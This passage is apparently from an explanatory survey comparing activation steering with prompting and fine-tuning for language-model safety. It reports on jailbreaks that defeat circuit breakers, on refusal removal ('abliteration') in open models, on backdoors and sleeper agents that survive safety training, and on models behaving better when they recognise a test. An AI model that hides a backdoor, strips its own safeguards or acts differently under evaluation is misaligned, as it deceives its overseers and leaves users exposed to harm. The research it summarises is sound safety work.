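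For example, suppose W leaves its input unchanged, v = (1, 2), s = (1, −1) and a = 0.5. The new matrix has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (1, 0).

| Input x | s·x | Vector added | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) |

The edit adds the vector for the first input, does nothing to the second and subtracts the vector for the third.

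Ablation also fits this form. Setting v = u, a = −1 and s = Wᵀu removes the part along u from every output of a layer. Here s·x is the projection of the layer's unedited output on u, and the edit subtracts that much of u.

LoRA adds several rank-one changes to a weight matrix, so at rank 8 a layer can add eight vectors, each scaled by its own coefficient that depends on the input. Zou and colleagues' LoRRA used LoRA to train steering into the weights.

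These identities are exact for the output of a single matrix. A change made before a nonlinear step is only approximately an addition to that step's output. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that weight edits and activation edits are equivalent to first order, meaning for small changes. They also derive conditions under which steering can replicate fine-tuning.

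*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering is another way of adapting a model, distinguished by being local and reversible. A developer who writes a vector into the weights can still subtract it later, but can no longer easily switch it on and off between requests.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient descent. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

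The researchers presented the edit as a sign that language models can read and write weights directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra did not work from the raw numbers in this case. It wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Its procedure will look familiar, as Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains:

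1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that looped.
2. It ran Qwen on all eight texts, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the productive average from the looping one. Scaled to length 1, this difference-in-means vector is the loop direction u.
3. It edited the last matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. This matrix has 3,584 columns, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of them. Astra changed selected columns w by the rule

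w → w − α(u·w)u

At α = 1, the column no longer writes along u. At α = 6, which Astra chose, a column that used to add 1 unit of u subtracts 5 units. Because every column changes by a multiple of u, the edit to each layer is a rank-one change like those described above. The edit adds u to the residual stream with a coefficient that depends on how active the edited columns are.

On practice problems, removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent. Setting α to 3 raised it to 48 per cent, and using α = 6 on only 64 columns per layer raised it to 55. Using a random direction instead gave 12.5 per cent. The final edit, which changed 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights, raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 13.8 to 67.1. The score on IFEval, a test of following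 instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3, because loops had also been spoiling answers outside mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33 per cent.

In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identified the edit as activation steering. They showed that it is a special case of pushing activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. In the notation above, Astra found the vector v from its texts and set s by a rule based on how much each selected column already wrote along u. Wang and colleagues kept the direction and trained s, which they call a "sensing vector", and this improved the edit further.

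Barry improved it in a different way, by choosing s with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. He labeled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive. The program then looked for the smallest s that pushed looping tokens at least a set distance away from u and moved productive tokens very little. Astra had spent about eight hours on this part of the search, and the program needed two or so runs of about a minute each. Barry's test scores, in per cent, differ slightly from the original ones:

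| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | None |
| Edited by Astra | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own answers | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

Barry's version matches Astra's while changing an eighth as many weights. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. In Barry's tests, the invented texts were only about four points better on mathematics and no better on IFEval (last row), perhaps because the program chose a new s for each direction.

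The sixfold gain in mathematics is less impressive than it sounds. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent on the same problems with its long reasoning mode off, Qwen's default setting. The edit therefore mostly recovered an ability that the loops had hidden. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's best edit raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7. This fits Turner and colleagues' doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

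The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that with 25 runs of Qwen instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1. It also notes that the original post did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings or a standard ablation.

### Neurons as steering vectors

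Each column that Astra edited belongs to one MLP neuron. The neuron computes a single number from the token's activation, and the layer adds that number times the neuron's column to the residual stream. This matches the rank-one formula, except that the coefficient passes through a nonlinear function, which can keep it near zero in most contexts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, used this fact in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to argue that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Earlier work had moved away from neurons partly because a single one often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel.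 In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John".

In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Arad and colleagues had already shown that what activates an SAE feature can differ from its effect on the model's output. For neurons, the effect seems to be more consistent than what activates them.

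Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" and tests whether such vectors are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and its Jacobian lens readout. This requires no labeled examples or new training. In open models, the chosen neurons' columns steered behavior about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

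This makes neurons an easy source of steering vectors, but a model has a fixed set of them, and there may be none that matches the concept a developer wants. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested the whole set in Qwen3-8B, pushing each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

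These edits are far from ordinary use, since each push starts at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. It is reduced in steps, to as little as half that typical length, only if the reply is incoherent. A random vector as long as the push might also change the answer, so the 4 per cent is hard to interpret without the same figure for random vectors.

### Fine-tuning that mostly learns one vector

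If neurons already contain many steering vectors, fine-tuning on narrow data may not need to create anything new. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. In the simplest case, the change in weights would just add one vector to the residual stream in almost every context.

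There is some evidence from emergent misalignment that fine-tuning can act like steering. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a model's activations shift even on unrelated web text. When researchers averaged that shift and added it to the fine-tuned model again, the model recommended extreme risks in answers that had nothing to do with finance. In a stronger test, Soligo and others (2025) took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and removed it from models fine-tuned in other ways, including on different data, which greatly reduced their misalignment.

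The most complete test concerns subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and others discovered. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without that instruction, on the numbers, and the student began to prefer owls. The numbers do not mention owls, so it was unclear how they passed on the preference.

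Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction acts on the teacher as a steering vector and that the student learns the same vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B with rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 number sequences, and computed two vectors from mean activations:

v(teacher) = original model with the instruction − original model without it

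v(student) = fine-tuned model − original model, both without the instruction

The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction.

A mean shift exists after any fine-tuning, so the similarity alone would prove little. Blank and colleagues therefore tested both ends of the process:

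| Vector | Added to the original model | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| v(teacher) | Numbers from the steered model pass on the trait | Numbers from the instructed teacher pass on almost none of it |
| v(student) | The model shows the trait without fine-tuning | The student loses more than half of the trait |

For the student, "removing" the vector means resetting the projection on it to the original model's value rather than to zero, which would be unnatural. The last result is the weakest. If the vector accounts for only a little over half of the student's behavior, other changes could account for the rest.

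The theory also predicts that a preference for an animal will not pass from teacher to student if that animal's vector cannot steer the original model. Across 16 animals on Qwen, the rank correlation between steering and learning was 0.752, and the student did not learn a preference for any of the four animals with a steering rate of zero. Peacocks looked like an exception because their vector steered well but the student had not learned the preference after two passes through the data. It had learned the preference after ten passes.

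The vectors also explain why subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student are different models. Steering a model with its own vector made number sequences from the same model easier to predict, which is what training rewards. Vectors from the model OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. The same concept has different side effects on each model's numbers, so the teacher's numbers contain no trace of a different model's vector.

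Blank and colleagues then replaced the instruction with ordinary steering and found that students learned the vector even when it was random. Those students did not acquire a trait, because a random vector has no meaning to transmit. Training can copy an edit to the activations into the weights whether or not the edit is visible in the text.

### Where one vector stops being enough

The account depends heavily on how the student learns. With full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change, students learned the vector less strongly and less consistently, and subliminal learning did not occur. LoRA's small number of rank-one changes may favor a solution in which one vector produces most of the effect.

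Whether the student learns the vector also depends on the optimizer. The gradients on the teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along the vector. In plain gradient descent, a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominate the updates, and the student doesn't learn the vector. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients, so the consistent component can accumulate.

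Even a student that can learn only a vector has trouble finding the right one. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives the teacher a known steering vector, trains a vector for the student on the teacher's output, and compares the two. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, which the paper explains as a noisy inverse problem, since the student has to infer the vector from its effects on the output. Suppose one number in the vector changes the output by 1 per unit and another by only 0.01. An error of 0.1 in the measured output then becomes an error of 0.1 in the first number but 10 in the second. Rescaling the updates by how sensitive the output is to each direction substantially corrected the student's vector.

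A single fixed vector also cannot produce some behaviors that vary with context. For example, a model that learns a thousand new facts must give a different output for each question. Blank and colleagues found a similar limit on their own task, where instructions that a difference-in-means vector approximated badly generally did not transfer.

An edit to the weights can go further because it can involve many vectors and many ways of switching them on. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* takes two small fine-tunes, one for a behavior and one for its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other:

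W(steered) = W + c [ΔW(behavior) − ΔW(opposite)]

This method applies the idea of a contrast pair to weights. Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from the other's cancels anything both learned, such as the format of the training answers. Steering with the difference changed traits such as sycophancy and often generalized further than activation steering.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

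If fine-tuning tends to learn a vector, a developer can try to supply that vector during training so that fine-tuning doesn't need to build it into the weights. Anthropic introduced this use of *persona vectors* in 2025. A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, and an automated process can build it from a short description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers use the layer where the vector steers most strongly.

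Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait from the finished model suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

This sounds backwards, but a small example shows why it can work. Suppose the training data fit best when activations move by 3 along the trait's direction. Normally the weights learn to produce that shift. If the developer adds a vector that moves activations by c, the weights only have to learn the rest:

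learned shift = 3 − c

With c = 3, the model already fits the data while the vector is added, so the weights learn no shift and the model doesn't show the trait once the vector is removed. With c = 2, the weights learn a shift of 1. With c = 5, they learn a shift of −2, and the finished model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

The example assumes that the trait requires only a shift along one direction. If the data also teach the trait in other ways, the model can still learn it in those ways. The vector can also keep the model from learning something the developer wants, such as a friendly tone, if the two overlap.

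Anthropic used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, to measure how much each method reduced general ability. Subtracting the vector after training lowered scores, while adding it during training lowered them little or not at all. One likely reason is that a model steered only during training runs without edits afterward, so nothing pushes its activations outside their usual range.

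Preventative steering requires a developer to know which trait to guard against before training starts. The same vectors can help identify that trait, because projections onto them show whether a trait is growing. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* offers preliminary evidence that directions in weight space can also reveal worrying traits during training, without anyone needing to find a prompt that makes the model behave badly.

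## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning for safety

Preventative steering still relies on fine-tuning, because the vector only affects how training changes the weights. To replace safety training, steering would have to change behavior on untested inputs, leave the model's abilities intact and withstand users who try to get around it. It would also have to cover dozens of behaviors at once, from refusing to help with weapons to admitting uncertainty. If the developer publishes the weights, steering would have to keep working on other people's computers.

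Prompting and fine-tuning don't fully meet these demands either, so the fairest test is to give every method the same task. Few researchers have done this. Ostermann and colleagues note that studies usually compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

### Steering and fine-tuning on the same data

Panickssery and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to make their steering vectors, once towards each behavior and once away from it. GPT-4 then rated the fine-tuned models' written answers from 0 to 10, as it had rated the steered model's. For six of the seven behaviors, the table shows the edits in the direction that a developer concerned with safety would probably choose.

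| Behavior and desired change | No edit | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs (lower) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Hallucination (lower) | 3.28 | 2.60 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Preferring immediate rewards (lower) | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy (lower) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Corrigibility (higher) | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Refusal (higher) | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

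Fine-tuning did better on three of these six behaviors and steering on the other three. Fine-tuning against hallucination made written answers worse, and fine-tuning against sycophancy left them unchanged, although the fine-tuned models answered over 90 per cent of the held-out multiple-choice questions correctly for most behaviors. Steering improved written answers for both behaviors. On corrigibility, fine-tuning raised the rating by 3.67 points and steering by 1.88. On the seventh behavior, labeled "survival instinct", fine-tuning raised and lowered the rating much more than steering did. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone only for corrigibility, and for refusal the combination cancelled the gain from fine-tuning.

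The setup of this comparison favors steering. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the settings for fine-tuning, and they trained the model to pick a letter, whereas developers train on full answers. Meta had also already given Llama 2 Chat safety training, so the results in the "steering" column come from steering a model that was already fine-tuned.

They also compared steering with system prompts on the 13-billion-parameter model, this time measuring the probability of the multiple-choice answer. In the safer direction, the vector had a larger effect than the prompt on four of the six behaviors, though some of the differences were tiny. For corrigibility, the probability was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For refusal, the prompt had a larger effect than the vector (0.95 against 0.86), and adding the vector to the prompt lowered the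 probability to 0.92.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering reduces general ability by turning 570 MMLU questions into choices between two answers and measuring the average probability the model gave the right one. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but guessing would give 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

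### AxBench and the lead of prompting

*AxBench* (2025) tested steering against prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger scale and found steering "far behind" both. Among the main methods, prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, then difference-in-means vectors, then SAE features.

Wu and colleagues compared RePS, their method for training steering vectors on preferences, with the same baselines. Another language model wrote a system prompt for each concept and could include examples. The researchers chose the steering coefficient using five instructions and tested it on five others. The second column of the table averages the four Gemma 2 test sets. The Gemma 3 scores come from a smaller, recalibrated set of 100 concepts, so they are comparable only within their own columns.

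| Method | Gemma 2, average | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector, trained with RePS | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoRA, trained on likelihood | 0.640 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 | – | – |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | – | – |

On Gemma 2, RePS closed about 73 per cent of the gap between difference-in-means steering and prompting on average, but results varied widely. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector scored 0.756 and the prompt 0.698. At layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.624 and the prompt 1.072. On the two Gemma 3 models, the vector reached 82 to 83 per cent of the prompt's score.

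A single trained vector also matched or beat fine-tuning with LoRA. However, the LoRA runs changed only four layers and used 72 pairs of responses per concept, and Wu and colleagues say that a wider search of settings might improve the LoRA results. More complicated edits to the activations were not reliably better than a single vector. For example, LoReFT, which learns several directions at each of four layers, averaged 0.770 on Gemma 2 with RePS but 0.436 on Gemma 3 27B.

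AxBench measures whether a method can insert a topic, such as apple trees, into an answer about something else. Prompting is hard to beat on this test because a prompt can name the topic. Many safety problems are harder to put into words. Telling a model to be honest doesn't specify what honesty requires in a particular case. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, instructing the model to be truthful did not raise accuracy, but steering it with a vector made from that instruction did.

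Prompting also tends to improve as models do. In *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025), Alex Turner and others at Google DeepMind trained vectors for Gemini using a version of Cao and colleagues' preference objective. On the first versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10 per cent and mostly preserved other abilities. Prompting worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the vectors no longer beat it, so the team ended the project. Wu and colleagues cite the result as a sign that the preference objective works less well on production-sized models.

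Steering comes closer to fine-tuning when researchers train an edit for every layer. Adila and colleagues reached accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. They applied each edit after the layer's output had been added to the residual stream. Training the weights and the edits together worked better than training either alone. But they measured accuracy on a moderate number of tasks and did not study side effects in depth. Their method also needs training data and gradient descent, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes steering attractive.

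### Sentiment, reading level and other broad properties

Steering does better relative to prompting when the target is a property of the whole text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested this on summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity, each from 100 contrast pairs, and compared steering with prompts that asked for more or less of the same property.

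On the smallest Llama model, summaries of news stories had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. A prompt asking for optimism raised this to 0.27, while a steering vector for positive sentiment raised it to 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at a coefficient of 2. On larger models, steering and prompting had about equally strong effects. The prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but above a coefficient of about 2 the vectors made the models repeat themselves and invent facts. For example, a model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article.

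Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the best balance between changing sentiment and preserving text quality. On Gemma 12B, moving average sentiment to 0.5 took a coefficient of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but a coefficient of only 0.5 when a matching prompt was added. Smaller coefficients damage the text less, so comparing the two methods separately understates how useful they are together. At high coefficients, however, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone.

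The toxicity vector produced toxic summaries only at strengths that also made the models repeat abusive words in loops. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. When they added a prompt asking for toxicity, Llama 3B wrote much more toxic text at moderate strengths. Safety training that withstands a prompt or a vector alone may therefore fail when the two are combined. The study can't show whether steering would make a toxic model safer, because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity.

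### Users who try to undo the defense

A user can tell a model to ignore its system prompt but not a vector that the operator adds to its activations. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues chose 20 rules that a program can check. Such a rule might require a telephone number in every answer. The researchers tried to stop the model from following each rule, using either a system prompt or steering, while the user's message told the model to disregard the system prompt.

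The scores again run from 0 to 2 and combine suppression of the rule with fluency and relevance.

| Defense | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.952 at layer 20, 0.518 at layer 31 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The prompts did worse on larger models, probably because those models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector was more robust in most cases, though at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B it scored slightly below the better prompt. Without an attack, prompting suppressed the target better than the vector did on every model, though this test used a different set of concepts.

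Wu and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behavior. As the number of examples grew, the steering vector held up much better than a system prompt placed first, and about as well as one placed last. When the system prompt is placed last, though, the model sometimes reveals it to the user.

This is the best evidence that steering can do something prompting can't. But a rule about telephone numbers is far simpler than a policy on dangerous requests, and the attacks targeted the system prompt. An attacker who knows about the vector could look for wording that produces the behavior in a way the vector doesn't block. In other experiments, adding a vector for an unrelated trait made jailbreaks more successful, so an operator who steers to fix one weakness may create another.

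### Circuit breakers

Training can also target activations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou and colleagues trained a model to disrupt its own processing when it begins to produce harmful text. During training, they compared its activations with those of a frozen copy, using a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations.

For a harmful text, let h be the frozen copy's activation and h′ the new model's. The loss is

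max(0, cosine of the angle between h and h′)

Training uses one loss for harmful texts and another for ordinary ones. For a harmful text, the loss depends on the cosine between the original activation h and the new activation h′, and it pushes h′ until it is perpendicular to h. If h is (3, 4), an h′ of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with it, so the loss is still high, while (4, −3) has a cosine of zero and no loss. For an ordinary text, the loss is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the activation close to where it was. Training starts with more weight on the harmful texts and gradually shifts it to the ordinary ones. LoRA weights store the resulting change to the model.

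Unlike a fixed steering vector, which makes the same change to every activation, circuit breakers learn which activations to change and how, so the model can behave normally on harmless requests. They can also take effect partway through an answer, so they don't depend on a harmful request being detected at the start. In the original tests, they greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of ability.

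Later attacks were more successful. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler got past the defense every time by optimizing the numerical vectors that represent the prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defenses including circuit breakers against people who used only conversation, and reported success rates above 70 per cent when they attacked over several messages. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against the same kinds of defense.

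Circuit breakers are therefore useful as safety training but do not solve the problem of jailbreaks. The gap between automated and human attacks is also a reason for caution about the RePS results, which come from two kinds of scripted attack.

### Many behaviors at once

Safety training usually teaches many behaviors together. If refusing weapons requests conflicts with answering chemistry homework, the training data can include examples of both, and the loss penalizes mistakes on either. Steering vectors lack this mechanism unless someone trains them jointly. Adding separately made vectors can produce too large an edit or an unexpected behavior, and most vectors affect dozens of behaviors besides the one they target.

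Refusal also has to depend on the request, so an operator would need conditional steering. But an operator who can reliably detect harmful requests could block them or return a standard refusal. The vector is more useful when the model should still answer but do so differently, for example with more caution.

Ostermann and colleagues note that merging several fine-tuned LoRA modules cleanly also remains difficult. Developers can avoid the problem by training one model on all the data, but there is no equally well-tested way to avoid it when combining steering vectors.

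### When the weights are public

Ordinary steering offers no protection once a developer publishes the weights. The code that runs the model adds the vector in a separate step, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave that step out. A developer could add the vector to one of the model's bias terms instead, but a user who finds the change can subtract it.

Safety training is only slightly harder to remove. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that anyone who can download an open model can remove most of its refusals while largely preserving its abilities. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had removed the refusal direction. Users have downloaded some of them millions of times.

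Safety training cannot guarantee that an open model will be used safely, and steering is not a substitute for that training. Steering is currently more effective at removing a model's safeguards than at adding them.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Anyone who downloads an edited model also has to trust the person who edited it. That person could have added a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Harabor and colleagues tested whether a user could switch off such a backdoor by steering, without knowing the trigger. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

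One steering direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study of models with hidden triggers. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single edit disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

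A toy model shows why it is hard to stop a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Suppose the backdoor activates when the projection of an activation on a trigger direction exceeds 5, and the trigger raises that projection to 9. Subtracting a vector of length 5 along the trigger direction lowers the projection to 4 and stops the backdoor. If the user's vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the trigger direction, subtracting a vector of the same length lowers the projection by just 0.5. The user would need a vector at least 40 units long to reach the threshold, and subtracting one that large could easily ruin the model's text. Real backdoors may not work through a single threshold, which would make an effective vector even harder to find.

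As with truthfulness, a direction that helps detect a property may do little to control it. An attacker may also be able to hide the signs that a probe relies on. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that the model's activations on poisoned inputs match those of a clean model.

Other detection methods have not solved the problem. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark with several kinds of attack. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably brought out the hidden behavior. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the weights of fine-tuned models to find behaviors that fine-tuning introduced. The method needs the original model for comparison but no training data, which is helpful because a user rarely has the data that an attacker used.

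Fine-tuning has also been unreliable for safety. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive standard safety training. Training against examples of bad behavior even taught some models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the backdoor. Tests of any method can miss a backdoor if nobody thinks to try its trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. An operator who checked only such a benchmark might think an edit was safe when it had spoiled the model's normal output.

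### How far alignment training carries over

Fine-tuning isn't clearly the best method because its effects don't always extend to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehavior fell almost to zero in a separate test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

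The more obvious approach, training a model on cases resembling the test, worked less well. It improved the model's score on the test but not its results in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed only that some training data carries over widely.

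Steering has much the same weakness. Vectors made from descriptions of a cautious person changed how models described themselves but not how they played risky games, just as training on test-like cases changed the test score but not the audit results. Fine-tuning gives developers more ways to address this. They can add situations, explanations and counterexamples to the training data until the model handles them all, whereas a single vector has the same direction in every situation.

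Training can also hide a problem instead of fixing it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone unlearning, a type of fine-tuning meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. The methods that generalized best appeared to work somewhat like backdoors, making the model behave differently when a topic came up. A low score on a hazardous-knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

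### Steering as a supplement

Steering can usefully supplement training because a vector is quick to make. Panickssery and colleagues could make one in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Fine-tuning used only about four times as much GPU time, but a full round of safety training would use far more. A developer who discovered a problem after release could try a vector the same day, then remove it once a retrained model was ready.

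Steering vectors also take little storage. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers. A rank-4 LoRA change to one square weight matrix of that width has 32,768, and most uses of LoRA change many matrices. Wu and colleagues point out that switching between LoRA modules for different users adds computation while the model runs. An operator could give each user a different vector, at a chosen strength, without keeping separate copies of the model.

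Reversibility matters most when an edit goes wrong. Ostermann and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure it because whether a method is reversible seems obvious. A developer can undo fine-tuning by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but that also discards everything else the model learned in the same round of training. Removing a steering vector doesn't undo all its effects, because text already in the conversation continues to influence the model.

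Testing may be the best use of steering for safety, because an edit used only in a test doesn't have to be safe to leave on. Panickssery and colleagues proposed using steering vectors to look for behaviors that safety training has suppressed but not removed. If a small edit makes a model behave harmfully, an unusual prompt might do the same, although a vector can produce activations that no prompt would. Finding no such edit is some evidence that the model is robust, but researchers can try only a small share of the possible directions.

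Some steering vectors can be found without specifying a target behavior. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, unsupervised steering vectors revealed a backdoor that fine-tuning had put into a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a simple arithmetic task. The same method also produced vectors that made a chat model agree to dangerous requests, without using any examples of such answers.

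Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the trigger for a known bad action, focusing on meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They trained vectors that made the model take the action without the trigger, then compared those vectors with SAE features to identify possible triggers. This method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. There are many ways to cause the same action, so a vector that causes it need not resemble the trigger.

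Shone and Dunlap had more success comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had given backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits from subliminal learning. The auditor needed both the original model and the fine-tuned one, but a developer checking its own work would have both.

The clearest documented use by a developer is also in testing. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its score can be misleading. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing a test and then reran the test. Some of these edits made misaligned behavior more common, which suggests that the model's awareness of being tested had improved its results. A prompt would be unlikely to have the same effect, because telling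 a model that it is not being tested may make it more suspicious.
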